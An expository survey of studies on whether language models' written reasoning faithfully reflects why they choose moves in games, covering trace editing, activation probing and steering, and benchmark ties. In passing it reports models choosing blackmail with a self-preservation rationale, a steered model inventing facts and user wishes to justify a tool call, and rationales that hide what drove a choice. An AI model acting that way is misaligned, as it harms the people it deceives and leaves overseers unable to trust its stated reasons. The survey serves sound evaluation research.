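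The fitted rules are partial evidence against this objection. If the verdicts had carried the results of deep search, the moves should have followed the full-tree values, but mostly they did not. A more direct test would be to delete a deep paragraph and have the model rewrite everything after it.

### Beliefs and moves in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

A Columbia University study, *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026), found a larger role for the text. One 14-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, played 250 games of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, 50 against each of five fixed programs. Each game lasted 30 rounds, but the prompt said only that there was a 70% chance of another round.

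The researchers cut each trace after every sentence and asked the model, in two multiple-choice questions, which kind of opponent it was facing and whether it would cooperate or defect. They recorded the probability of each answer. The table compares the results before any reasoning with those after the full trace. The last column gives the median point in the trace after which the belief about the opponent no longer moved away from its final value.

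| Opponent | Identified correctly, before → after | Probability of the best move, before → after | Belief settles at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 91% → 96% | 34% → 94% | 29% |
| Always cooperates | 2% → 88% | 27% → 83% | 40% |
| Plays at random | 0% → 26% | 32% → 87% | 67% |
| Grim Trigger | 10% → 21% | 41% → 88% | 82% |
| Tit for Tat | 49% → 51% | 71% → 35% | 88% |

The move settled much later, at a median of 98% of the trace. Against every opponent, changes in the belief also tended to come before changes in the move. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube conclude that the model identifies its opponent and then chooses its move.

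The text clearly changed the model's move, but it is less certain that it did so by changing the model's beliefs about its opponent. Defection is the best move against the first three opponents in the table, and cooperation is the best move against Tit for Tat, so the model defected about 30% of the time against all four before reasoning and between 65% and 94% of the time afterwards. Much of the improvement could come from a general shift towards defection. Against the random player, the model usually failed to identify its opponent but still made the best move 87% of the time. The spread in defection rates after reasoning suggests that beliefs mattered to some extent, and the researchers found that the model tended to cooperate with Tit for Tat when it identified that opponent correctly.

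They also removed single sentences, but did not count changed moves. Instead, they kept the later text fixed and measured how far the removal shifted the model's predictions of each later word, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ p(x) × ln(p(x) / q(x))

Here p(x) is the probability of word x given the full trace, and q(x) is its probability with the sentence removed. In one round against the program that always cooperates, removing a sentence about the opponent's consistent cooperation changed the model's predictions for later sentences about who the opponent was.

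This measure shows which sentences depend on one another, but a sentence can score highly even if removing it doesn't change the move. Suppose the model has only two possible next words, and removing a sentence lowers the probability of "Defect" from 90% to 60%. The divergence is a substantial 0.23, but "Defect" is still the more likely move.

### Concepts that never reach the text

Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube also looked for ideas that the model did not write down. They used a Jacobian lens, a tool that estimates which words the model's current internal state makes it more likely to produce later. In one round against Tit for Tat, "exploit" appeared among the lens's top words 605 tokens before the model first wrote it. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

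Across all the games, words such as "sucker" and "vulnerable" appeared among the lens's top 20 but never in that round's trace in 96.9% of rounds. The same was true of words about exploitation in 73.9% of rounds, words about punishment in 70.6%, and words about reciprocity in only 2.4%.

If a fear of exploitation affects the move without appearing in the trace, no edit to the trace can remove it. But the study doesn't show that these concepts affected the move, because the researchers didn't test whether suppressing them changed it. A related word can also easily turn up at least once when there are twenty words at each position in a long trace. And the model may have written the same idea in other words, such as "take advantage of me".

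### How both findings can hold

One study suggests that models ignore much of what they write, and the other suggests that writing changes what they do. Both can be right because they concern different kinds of text. "The opponent always cooperates" is a fact about the current game. A model can act on it by comparing the 5 points for defecting with the 3 for cooperating, without working backward through a tree of possible replies. The text that seemed to have no effect in four-in-a-row was about what might happen several moves later.

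The findings on timing are harder to reconcile. Qwen3-Next rarely changed its move when the researchers removed its final decision, whereas the Columbia model's move seemed to settle only at the end. But the probability of a move can keep rising after the model has come to prefer it. If the probability of defecting is 60% halfway through the trace, 90% at three quarters and 99% after "so I will defect", the move settles in the last sentence by the Columbia study's measure, even though the model preferred defecting from the middle onwards.

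In the researchers' own case study, a round against the program that always cooperates, the belief settled around the midpoint of the trace. The probability of defecting then rose sharply within about five sentences and stayed high. Reporting the last point at which the more likely move changed would be more useful.

The games and models also differ, so the comparison can't show how much either result generalises. An evaluator could combine the two methods by deleting every sentence in the repeated-game traces that identifies the opponent, making the model answer immediately, and counting how many moves change.

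### Replacing a step with its opposite

Deleting a reason is a mild test, because the model may have others. A stronger one replaces the reason with its opposite. Khanzadeh (2026), in *Project Ariadne*, sets this out formally. A model receives a question q, writes steps s₁ to sₙ and gives an answer a. The evaluator replaces step k with a contradictory step, written do(sₖ = s′ₖ), and the model writes the later steps again and gives a new answer a*. If S(a, a*) is the similarity of the two answers on a scale from 0 to 1, the sensitivity score is

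φ = 1 − S(a, a*)

For a single move in a game, S is 1 if the move stays the same and 0 if it changes, so the average φ is the share of moves that changed. Khanzadeh counts it as a violation of faithfulness when the answers remain very similar despite a strong enough edit.

The experiments used general questions, not games. When the first step of GPT-4o's reasoning was reversed, the violation rate was 92% for general knowledge, 96% for science and 20% for mathematics. The paper describes 500 queries but gives an overall rate of 76.7% for 30 traces. The rates for the three subjects can't all come from those 30 traces, because the first two alone would need at least 35, so it is unclear how much data they are based on.

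Khanzadeh calls the unchanged answers "Reasoning Theater", which seems too strong, because a model that corrects a false premise may be reasoning well. In one case, the edited first step denied that humans cause climate change, and GPT-4o still reached almost the same answer as before. The paper notes that the model often corrects the contradiction in a later step and returns to the usual answer.

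An evaluator would run into the same problem in the Prisoner's Dilemma by changing "the match has a 10% chance of ending" to 75% in the trace while the prompt still says 10%. A careful model would check the prompt, correct the figure and cooperate. A better edit would change something the prompt leaves open, such as a guess about the opponent's next move.

Some edits should not change the move. Suppose a model playing a single round writes "my opponent will probably cooperate, but defecting pays more either way, so I will defect". Changing "cooperate" to "defect" should make no difference, because defection is dominant. The sensitivity score would make this model look unfaithful even though it followed its own argument. Before running the test, the evaluator should work out which move the edited argument supports, and then count a violation only if the model does not make that move.

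### Injecting a wrong rationale

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Critical Training*, tested both removing and replacing the reasoning text on the same decisions. The decisions came from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks with no opponent, such as cleaning a cloth and putting it in a cabinet. In each of 400 cases, the model had to choose the better of two actions, one of which came from an expert. The researchers compared the original Qwen3-8B with a version they had trained by rewarding it for picking the expert's action.

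The model chose its move after writing its own reasoning, without any reasoning, or after the researchers inserted a plausible but wrong rationale as if the model had written it.

| Result | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with its own reasoning | 45.00% | 86.50% |
| Correct with no reasoning | 46.25% | 80.75% |
| Correct after the wrong rationale | 2.25% | 50.75% |
| Chose the action that the wrong rationale favoured | 81.75% | 28.25% |

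Removing the original model's reasoning barely changed its accuracy, but inserting a wrong rationale changed it greatly. These results are compatible because the removal test measures whether the model does better with its own text, while the injection test measures whether any text can change its action. A rationale can change a move even if the model's own rationales usually don't, for instance if they usually justify moves it has already chosen.

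Accuracy may also hide changes in the model's choices. The original model was right in 180 cases with its reasoning and 185 without, but in principle these could be entirely different cases. An evaluator should compare the choices case by case.

After training, the model followed the wrong rationale far less often, yet its own reasoning helped it more, by 5.75 percentage points. A model that resists a bad argument may be evaluating the argument and rejecting it, rather than ignoring its reasoning.

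### Following an argument or copying a move

Each wrong rationale favoured a particular action, so a model that followed one may have used its argument or just copied the action it named. The pruning experiment in four-in-a-row has the same ambiguity, since restoring the depth-1 paragraphs restored both the name of the chosen move and the reasons for it.

An evaluator can separate the two by varying the argument and the named move independently. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the inserted text could take four forms:

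| Inserted text | If the model follows arguments | If the model copies the named move |
|---|---|---|
| Argument for defecting, then "so I will defect" | Towards D | Towards D |
| Argument for defecting, no move named | Towards D | No push |
| Argument for defecting, then "so I will cooperate" | Towards D | Towards C |
| "I will defect", no argument | No push | Towards D |

Only the last three rows can distinguish between the explanations. The third is the most informative but also the least natural, because few models would write it themselves.

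### Edited text may be unnatural

A model may treat its own text differently from text it would never have written. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Thought Branches*, using scenarios where models sometimes resort to blackmail or whistleblowing. They inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns and similar thoughts into the models' reasoning. These sentences were handwritten, taken from other models, or taken from the same model in another context. All three kinds had effects close to zero on average.

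They then had the model write many possible next sentences at the same point and kept those that expressed the intended thought. These sentences had much larger effects than the handwritten edits, and in some cases eliminated the blackmail. A handwritten edit that leaves the move unchanged is therefore poor evidence that the reason doesn't matter. But the model's own sentences may have contained something besides the intended thought, which could explain part of their larger effect.

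Macar and colleagues also found that models often restate an idea after someone removes it. They kept resampling until the idea no longer appeared, then measured the effect on the decision. Statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which a reader would naturally take as the motive, disappeared after roughly one to four attempts and had almost no effect on whether the model chose blackmail. Sentences that set out a plan were harder to remove and had more effect on the decision.

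Napa and colleagues found little sign that models react badly to edited reasoning because they detect the tampering. They changed half of the traces of four open models and told the models that changes were possible. The models were usually only slightly better than chance at telling which traces had changed, and no better than chance without the warning. When told that someone had inserted an irrelevant step, they found it between 42.5% and 89.5% of the time on one set of questions, but they almost never located a paraphrased or deleted step.

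This is reassuring for small deletions, but less so for the edits that matter most in games. Napa and colleagues cite earlier, informal work in which models were more likely to notice an edit that contradicted their instructions or affected their decision. An edit's odd wording can also change what a model does even if the model doesn't report the edit.

### Redundant reasons hide each other

A reason can matter even if deleting it changes nothing, because another reason may be enough to support the same move. Suppose a trace gives two reasons to cooperate, that the match will probably be long and that the opponent has always cooperated. In this invented example, the evaluator tests every combination:

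| Reasons left in the trace | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|
| Both | 95% |
| Long match only | 93% |
| Opponent's record only | 92% |
| Neither | 40% |

Each reason raises cooperation by more than 50 percentage points when the other has been deleted, but deleting only one lowers cooperation by just 2 or 3 points. Testing only single deletions would therefore make both reasons seem to have little effect.

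*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) measures whether a reasoning step is necessary by disturbing it while the other steps stay intact, and whether it is sufficient by disturbing it after weakening the others. A step can count as real reasoning on either measure.

Removing one step at a time can't distinguish steps a model ignores from steps it uses but could do without. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports that o4-mini's steps were necessary 74–88% of the time on five of six tasks, while Grok-4's were almost never necessary. The paper acknowledges that if a model has several routes to an answer, its steps can seem unnecessary even when the model used them, so Grok-4 may or may not have used its steps.

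Testing every combination of five reasons requires 32 versions of the trace, and each additional reason doubles that number. The prompt can also supply a reason that the evaluator has deleted. If the evaluator removes every mention of the opponent's record from the trace, the model can still read that record in the match history. Removing it there too would change the game, so the result would no longer apply to the original position.

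## Reading the model's internal state when it chooses

An evaluator who has the model's weights can examine its internal state as well as edit what it writes. As an LLM processes each token, every layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, which later layers use to predict the next token. Just before the model outputs a move, these numbers may contain information about how the opponent plays, even if the model has written nothing about it.

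When a model writes "my opponent usually plays A, so I will play B", this rationale is faithful only if the activations contain that information about the opponent and the information affects the move. The sentence shows only that the model reported the information, which may not have affected the move. A model can also have information that it neither uses nor reports.

### How a linear probe works

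A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads one fact from the activations. Researchers run the model on many games in which they know the fact, such as how often the opponent plays A, and save the activations h from just before the move. They then fit weights W and constants b so that

softmax(Wh + b)

comes close to the right answer. (Softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities that add up to 1.) The model itself stays the same. If the probe also gives good answers for new games, the activations contain the information.

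Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, fitted probes to Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B in three kinds of game:

- **Repeated matrix games.** Two players choose A or B. The payoffs are random, and the opponent plays A with a fixed probability that the model has to infer.
- **A larger Kuhn poker.** Three players each get one card from a deck of 20 and bet for up to three rounds.
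- **The Chameleon.** Four players each give a one-word clue to a secret word, but one of them, the chameleon, doesn't know the word.

For the matrix games, they used 65% of 4,000 games to fit the probes, 15% to choose settings and 20% for the final test. They also asked the models directly, by adding a question about the hidden fact to the same prompt. To answer a question, the model has to do more computation and put the result into words, whereas a probe reads the model's internal state just before it moves.

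The probes were more accurate than the models' reports on four of the five hidden facts: the opponent's mix of moves, the game's equilibrium, an opponent's card and the identity of the chameleon. The reports were more accurate only for the secret word, where the researchers used a cruder readout instead of a trained probe. The comparison somewhat favours the probes, because the researchers trained them on many correct answers and gave the models no such training.

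A probe might also infer the answer itself instead of reading it from Llama's activations. To check, the researchers gave the same kind of classifier the raw facts from the prompt in place of the activations. This classifier did no better than chance at finding the equilibrium or the opponent's type, so Llama must have done some of that inference. But it was nearly as good as the probe at estimating the opponent's mix of moves, so the "belief" about the opponent's strategy that the researchers describe may be little more than a tally of past moves.

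These beliefs also became less responsive as games went on. By round 10 of the matrix games, the correlation between changes in the decoded belief and the changes that Bayes' rule requires had fallen to less than half its initial value. A probe result from round 2 may therefore not describe the model in round 15.

A model can choose a good move without relying on the belief that a textbook explanation would cite. In one test, the model could identify the opponent's type only by working out an equilibrium from each of two payoff tables and comparing both with the opponent's past moves. The probes did worst in this test, yet Llama chose the best response to the true type 94% of the time. The researchers suggest that it may have chosen directly from the payoffs and past moves.

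### Steering tests whether the model uses the information

Steering adds a direction v to the activations while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

Here α sets the strength of the push. Researchers can use the probe's weights as v, or subtract the average activations in one situation from those in another. If v represents "the opponent plays A often" and the model uses that information, the push should change its move as if the opponent had played A more often. The Columbia study read out the model's internal state but did not run this test.

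Sobotka and colleagues used their probes' weights to steer the model and compared its choices with those it made when the belief was true. In the matrix games, steering brought the model closer to those choices in around 70% of trials, against 50% by chance. For gpt-oss in poker, the figure was about 50%. It was also near chance in The Chameleon, but the steering direction there came from the cruder readout.

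The choice of games may explain part of this weakness. If all the payoffs are independent random numbers, then in about half the games one of the model's two moves is better whatever the opponent does, and the model's belief about the opponent should make no difference. In the paper's sample prompt, for example, A gives the model 4.2 or 4.4 points and B gives it 9.6 or 7.9, so B is always better. If steering did no better than chance in that half of the games, it would have to succeed in 90% of the others to reach 70% overall. An evaluator should steer a belief only in games where the best move depends on that belief.

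Steering can have a much stronger effect. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) fixed the strength of a single direction at one layer of Llama-3-8B as it played the Prisoner's Dilemma. As they raised this strength, the probability of cooperating rose steadily from 0 to 92.5%. But when they extracted the direction again from fresh prompts, they got a different one that had little effect. So when steering fails, it may be because the researchers have the wrong direction.

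The pattern they found inside the model also depended on the words "Cooperate" and "Defect", and disappeared when they renamed the moves "Circle" and "Square". Three larger models that had cooperated at least 89% of the time under the usual names cooperated only 36–52% of the time under the new ones, with the same payoffs. If one of these models had written that it was cooperating to build trust, it would have left out the name of the move, which affected its choice a good deal.

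### What the models could have earned

Sobotka and colleagues also calculated the expected payoff the models would have received in 1,000 matrix games by playing the best response to the belief the probe decoded. It was higher than the expected payoff from the models' own play in about 95% of games.

That figure counts any gain, however small. Even a model that chooses the better move with 99% probability would gain by always choosing it. The size of the shortfall is more informative. Llama covered 34.4% of the distance between random play and the best possible play, which is like choosing the better move about 67% of the time (0.5 + 0.344/2) if every game has equal stakes. If it had always played the best response to its decoded beliefs, it would have closed 96.2% of the remaining gap.

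So the models played much worse than their own information allowed. But about half of these games have a dominant move, so a player could make much of that improvement without any belief about the opponent. Some of the failures may therefore come from comparing the payoffs badly rather than from ignoring beliefs. Writing the decoded belief into the prompt changed the models' moves considerably but did not consistently raise their payoffs.

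The labels of the moves also affected Llama's choices. Llama often gave A more than 90% probability when A was the best response to the decoded belief, but B's probability was much lower and varied widely when B was the best response. Listing B first made no difference, so the bias depended on the letter rather than the position. Such a bias can also distort benchmark scores when two moves are equally good. A model is unlikely to write that it chose a move because of its label, so evaluators may not detect this bias by reading its rationales.

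A newer model, GPT-5.4 mini, did better. The researchers could not probe it, so they compared its play with the best responses to the beliefs it stated when asked. Those responses would have raised its payoff in only 8.5% of games where it had two moves to choose from, but in 28.1% of games where it had three. The extra wrong move can't account for the whole increase, because a random player's error rate would rise only from 50% to 67%. GPT-5.4 mini also had a label bias, but towards B.

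### An objection to the probes

The direction a probe finds might capture only part of the representation that determines the move. Steering along that direction would then have little effect, even if the model relied heavily on its belief about the opponent.

Sobotka and colleagues reply to this objection that the models are still failing to use the information they have. Every later part of the network first reads the activations linearly, so it can easily access information that a linear probe can find. If whatever determines the move doesn't fully use that information, the model is converting its beliefs into moves badly. They add that their payoff comparison involves no steering, so the objection doesn't affect it.

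This reply is a good defence of the claim that the models could have played better, but it is less useful to an evaluator who wants to know why a model made a particular move. If a model writes "my opponent usually plays A" and steering that belief doesn't change its move, the stated reason may have had no effect, or the probe may have found the wrong direction. Both would count as a failure to use available information under this reply, but the rationale is unfaithful only in the first case.

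Under the study's standard prompt, the model had to give only the letter of its move and "not say anything else". The probing and steering results therefore concern choices made without written reasons, which is the study's main limitation as evidence about rationales.

In an appendix, the researchers report tests of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned in a scratchpad before answering. Their stated beliefs were much more accurate in almost every test, and their label bias mostly disappeared. The researchers noticed that Claude wrote its beliefs about the opponent's strategy in its reasoning, which may have helped it act on them. But they could not examine either model's internal state, so these results don't show whether the written beliefs determined the moves.

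### Probing a model that reasons first

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, examined the internal state of a model that reasoned before it moved. The model, gpt-oss-20b, navigated a 9 × 9 grid with no opponent, where it had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. At each step, it saw the whole grid, wrote a reasoning trace and chose one of four directions.

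The researchers defined the belief-action gap as the expected value of the best move, given the decoded belief about the grid, minus the expected value of the move the model chose. They inferred the values from the model's own choices. The average gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it. Yet the probes became worse at reading the state, identifying the model's exact position 34.8% of the time before reasoning and only 13.1% afterwards.

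Reasoning seems to have improved the match between the model's beliefs and its moves without improving the beliefs themselves. But the measure is rough, because the inferred values predicted only 29.2% of the model's moves before reasoning and 45.2% after it, compared with 25% for random guessing among four directions. The state may also have been harder to read after reasoning simply because the model had finished using it and was about to output a direction.

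In three cases, the model walked into a wall although it correctly reported, when asked, that the way was blocked. It apparently didn't use this fact when choosing its move. But the question came in a separate run, so the model may have worked out the answer only when asked.

The researchers then compared editing the trace with editing the activations. After each edit, they made the model choose a move immediately.

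| Edit | Result |
|---|---|
| Use part of a trace from a decision that ended in a different move | That move got 60–67% probability and the original move 13–17% |
| Add a sentence saying that the model's second choice is correct | The model switched to it in 62.5–100% of cases, depending on how confident it had been |
| Add a neutral sentence | The preferred move changed in 9.6% of cases |
| Steer the activations towards a target move | The model switched to it in 3.6% of cases |
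| Push the activations in a random direction | The model switched to the target move in 3.6% of cases |
| Replace all activations at one layer for the last 12 tokens of reasoning with those from another decision | The model switched to that decision's move in 20.8% of cases |

This suggests that the text influences the move more than the activations the researchers edited. But the added sentence named a move, so the model may have just copied it. The edits to the activations also covered at most the last 12 tokens of reasoning. The model could still use the rest of the trace, which may be why even replacing all of those activations usually failed.

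### When the text stops affecting the answer

A trace can matter early on and still end with reasons that change nothing. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the point at which this happens in gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B. They cut each trace after every sentence, forced an answer and recorded the model's confidence in it, p. The commitment boundary is the sentence i with the largest rise in confidence:

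Δᵢ = pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁

In gpt-oss, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the next largest. On average, the boundary came 43–68% of the way through gpt-oss's traces, depending on the task, but only 13–23% of the way through Gemma's. Many later sentences expressed doubt or rechecked the answer, but the answer hardly ever changed.

Okcu and colleagues found a similar midpoint for gpt-oss in the grid world, where its preferred move stopped changing 49% of the way through the median trace. The preference had changed six times on average before that, and it settled gradually.

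Scalena and colleagues also altered 20% of the numbers in gpt-oss's traces on competition mathematics. The answer stayed the same in 61% of runs when the altered numbers came before the boundary and in 95% when they came after it. But when the researchers altered the earlier numbers, they also removed everything after the boundary, so the model had no later text that could correct the error. Altering half of the later numbers changed 28% of answers, so the later text did have some effect.

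The tasks were mathematics, logic and science questions, with no games. The researchers also excluded every trace where the model could answer correctly without reasoning. In a game as familiar as the Prisoner's Dilemma, the boundary could come before the first sentence of the reasoning.

They also caution that text after the boundary could have uses that a forced answer doesn't reveal, and that forcing an answer may commit a model to a choice when it would otherwise have kept reasoning. Still, an evaluator can apply the method to a game by forcing a move after each sentence. If the model already gives C a 95% probability ten sentences before it writes about trust, the sentence about trust probably didn't settle the move, although the same idea could have affected the choice earlier without appearing in the text.

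### Reasons that follow an internal push

In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) tested whether a probe of Qwen3-4B's and GLM-Z1-9B's internal states could predict if they would call a software tool or answer without one. The probe's predictions were already good before the models had written a word, and they matched its predictions at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time.

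The researchers then steered the models towards or away from a tool call. At the strongest setting, this reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the question set and whether the steering was towards or away from the call. Steering in an unrelated direction reversed no decisions.

Qwen's written reasons often changed to fit the choice that steering produced. In one case, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. Qwen normally explained that it couldn't play music. Under steering, it instead reasoned that it should set the volume to 100. On one set of questions, two LLM judges agreed on how to classify 58 of the responses in which steering had made Qwen call a tool. In 53 of these, they found that Qwen had invented facts or user wishes to support the call.

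The researchers kept steering while the model wrote, so the steering could have produced the invented reasons, which then led to the call. In that case, the reasons would not be post hoc rationalisation, although they look like it. A cleaner test would be to steer the model only before it starts reasoning, or to steer it throughout and then give its written reasoning to an unsteered model.

### Messages about future moves

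A message to another player can also state an intention. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had four small open models exchange non-binding messages before each round of four repeated games. Players changed their move between rounds 18.9% of the time with messages, compared with 63.8% without them.

To separate the effects of different messages, the researchers replayed the same histories, changing only the current message. Seeing its own message lowered Qwen 2.5 7B's expected rate of switching by 4.7 percentage points, while seeing its partner's message lowered it by 12.9 points. For Gemma and Granite, the model's own message had almost no effect. This is only indirect evidence about stated intentions, because the study measured how steadily a model played, not whether it did what it had announced.

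They also found a direction in the activations that separated messages about mutual benefit from self-interested ones. Removing it while Qwen chose its moves in the Prisoner's Dilemma raised switching from 6% to 70%. Qwen's play evidently depended on something in that direction, but that may have been the move a message favoured rather than the reason it gave. The researchers didn't remove a random direction for comparison.

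### Who can run these tests

Probing and steering require access to the model's activations, which in practice means having its weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can run these tests on open-weight models such as Llama, Qwen, Gemma and gpt-oss. If a model is available only through a company's servers, the company has to run the tests or give someone else access to the activations. Sobotka and colleagues used compressed versions of their two larger models to save memory, and the full versions gave similar results in a check on Qwen3 models.

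An outside evaluator can still ask a closed model what it believes about its opponent, calculate the best response to that belief, and compare that response with the model's move, as the researchers did with GPT-5.4 mini. As with the other consistency checks, a match doesn't show that the model used the stated belief to choose its move.

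## When several moves are equally good: ties and benchmark scores

In a tie, the rules and payoffs justify two or more moves equally, so something else has to determine which one the model plays. The model can therefore give sound reasons for its move that don't explain why it chose that move over the other tied moves. If a benchmark's answer key accepts only one of them, the benchmark rewards whatever makes a model pick that one.

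### Three kinds of tie

The simplest tie is between moves with equal payoffs. In this game, nobody else's choice affects the player's points:

| Move | Points |
|---|---|
| A | 10 |
| B | 10 |
| C | 4 |

A game can also have several equilibria. Here two players who can't communicate each choose A or B, and earn points only if they match:

| | Other player chooses A | Other player chooses B |
|---|---|---|
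| **Player chooses A** | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
| **Player chooses B** | 0, 0 | 10, 10 |

In a coordination game where two players get the same payoff for matching on A as on B, A is the best response for a player who thinks the other is more than 50% likely to choose A, but the payoffs don't support that belief over the opposite one. A game can have several equilibria without a tie. In the stag hunt, for example, one equilibrium has higher payoffs and the other is safer, so a player can weigh the higher payoff against the lower risk.

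Finally, a game may have a mixed equilibrium, in which players randomise and are indifferent among the moves they randomise over. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested six models on a version of matching pennies, where the row player wants to match and the column player wants to mismatch. In one version, the payoffs (Row's first) are:

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
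| **Row plays Top** | $40, $10 | $10, $20 |
| **Row plays Bottom** | $10, $20 | $20, $10 |

In equilibrium, Row plays Top half the time and Column plays Left a quarter of the time. Row's two moves then earn the same on average:

Top: 0.25 × $40 + 0.75 × $10 = $17.50

Bottom: 0.25 × $10 + 0.75 × $20 = $17.50

Row still can't safely play Top every time, because Column would respond by always playing Right. A pattern of moves can therefore be a mistake in this equilibrium even though no single move can be.

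### Reasons that apply to both moves

Suppose a model in the first game writes "A earns 10 points, which is the most I can get, so I choose A". This explains why it didn't choose C, but not why it chose A over B, which also earns 10 points. An evaluator can check for this by swapping the names of the tied moves throughout the rationale. If the argument is just as good after the swap, it can't be the reason the model chose one tied move over the other. The rationale may still be faithful about why the model rejected C.

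Foster's experiment included a version of matching pennies in which Row's top prize was twice the base prize, so the payoffs gave Row no reason to prefer Top or Bottom. When the models reasoned in writing, they chose whichever move came first in the prompt 97–100% of the time. Gemma 4 did so in all 1,440 runs. Yet the word "arbitrary" appeared in 30% to 99% of the replies at one prize level, depending on the model.

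The word "arbitrary" is accurate about the payoffs, but it suggests that the choice could easily have been different, when the order of the moves predicted it almost perfectly. A rationale that mentions only the payoffs and calls the choice arbitrary leaves out the one fact an evaluator would need to predict it.

Some rationales do give a reason that favours one move. When Claude Haiku 5.5 played Column in the versions with larger prizes, it chose Right about four times out of five. Foster read 20 of its replies, ten for each move. The reason given for Right was that it has more weight in the equilibrium, and the reason given for Left was that it raises the players' combined earnings.

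Both considerations were available every time, and the same prompt could lead to either move. So the evaluator has to ask why a particular reply relied on one consideration and not the other. The argument for Right is also mistaken. Both moves earn the same against an equilibrium opponent, so Right isn't the better move just because Column plays it 75% of the time in equilibrium.

### What may settle a tie

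At least five things could settle a tie, and each predicts a different response when the evaluator changes the test:

| What settles the tie | How to detect it |
|---|---|
| Chance | Repeated runs of the same prompt give different moves |
| The order or labels of the options | The choice changes when the evaluator reorders or renames them |
| A salient option that a partner would also pick | The choice changes with the description of the partner |
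| A social norm, such as fairness | The choice changes with the other player's earnings, even if the model's own payoffs stay tied |
| Assumed author intent | The choice changes with cues about what the test's author wants |

Assumed author intent is the model's guess about which move the test's writer wants or will mark as correct. It can combine with other causes, such as the order of the moves, if the model guesses that the author put the preferred move first.

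Chance seems to affect the models' choices less than their random sampling of words would suggest. In Foster's tied version of the game, the models rarely varied their choice when the order was fixed. Labels can also affect the choice, as Llama's preference for the letter A showed.

### Focal points

The economist Thomas Schelling observed that people often coordinate without communicating by choosing an option that stands out, which he called a focal point. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two people who each choose a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize if they match. Random choices would match 1% of the time, but people often converge on 1, 50 or 100.

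The researchers gave more than 20 models a set of questions that an earlier study had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. One question offered Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening, each worth 10 points. There were three versions of each question:

- **Pick:** the player earns the points for whichever option they choose.
- **Guess:** the player earns the points only by guessing what a partner chose.
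- **Coordinate:** both players earn the points if they choose the same option.

For the question about times of the week, "pick" is a tie between equal payoffs and "coordinate" is a tie between several equilibria.

To measure agreement, Aharon and colleagues calculated the chance that two randomly chosen answers are the same. If mⱼ of n answers name option j, this is

Σ mⱼ(mⱼ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

They then multiplied it by the number of options. A score of about 1 means that the answers agree no more than random choices would, and with five options a score of 5 means that everyone agrees. These are the average scores on the Nottingham questions:

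| Version | People | Llama models (70B) | Qwen models (72B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 |
| Coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

People's choices varied when they had no reason to match and converged when they did. The models agreed with one another almost as much without a partner as with one. Their agreement in the "coordinate" version is weak evidence that they were thinking about a partner, since most of it could come from tendencies they show even without one. Aharon and colleagues describe the models as outperforming people at "pick", but that version doesn't reward agreement.

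The table also makes the models look somewhat better than they are, because it pools answers only within a model family, and similar models agree more easily. When the researchers pooled answers from Llama, Qwen and gpt-oss models, people did clearly better than the models at guessing and coordinating on the Nottingham questions.

The models' focal points sometimes differed from people's. Asked to choose among 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people mostly preferred 2000 when guessing, but many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime. Asked to choose among Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, people converged on Florida, while models tended to take the first option in the list. With more reasoning, gpt-oss-120B wrote more elaborate rationales, but they often still ended by selecting the first option.

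Taking the first option may be reasonable. The prompts for "guess" and "coordinate" described the partner as another LLM, and if both models see the same list, the first option is an excellent focal point. However, the researchers shuffled the lists, and the prompt didn't guarantee that the partner would see the same order. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* gives a more pessimistic picture of models' coordination in general, reporting that frontier models failed to coordinate with unfamiliar partners even in very simple settings, partly because they reasoned poorly about what the partner would do.

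In a coordination game, playing well includes working out what a partner will find salient, because the payoff depends on the partner's choice. A model that writes "most people would choose Florida" is giving a good reason to choose Florida. But whoever wrote the answer key isn't a player, so in the "pick" version, correctly guessing which option that person prefers can't earn the model more points in the game.

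If two moves are equally good but the answer key accepts only one, a model can raise its benchmark score by picking the same move as the key's author. Some models may be good at this kind of coordination, but the benchmark isn't supposed to measure it.

### How ties distort a benchmark score

Suppose a benchmark has 70 games with one best move and 30 with two equally good moves, but its answer key accepts only one move per game. Model 1 breaks ties by guessing which move the benchmark's author prefers, while Model 2 picks at random.

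| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in the 70 games with one best move | 56 | 56 |
| Matches with the key in the 30 ties | 27 | 15 |
| Score out of 100 | 83 | 71 |

Both models solve 80% of the games that test skill, so the 12-point gap comes entirely from the ties. In general, if a fraction t of the games are ties and two models match the key in fractions g₁ and g₂ of them, the ties contribute

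t × (g₁ − g₂)

to the gap between their scores. Here that is 0.3 × (0.9 − 0.5), or 12 percentage points.

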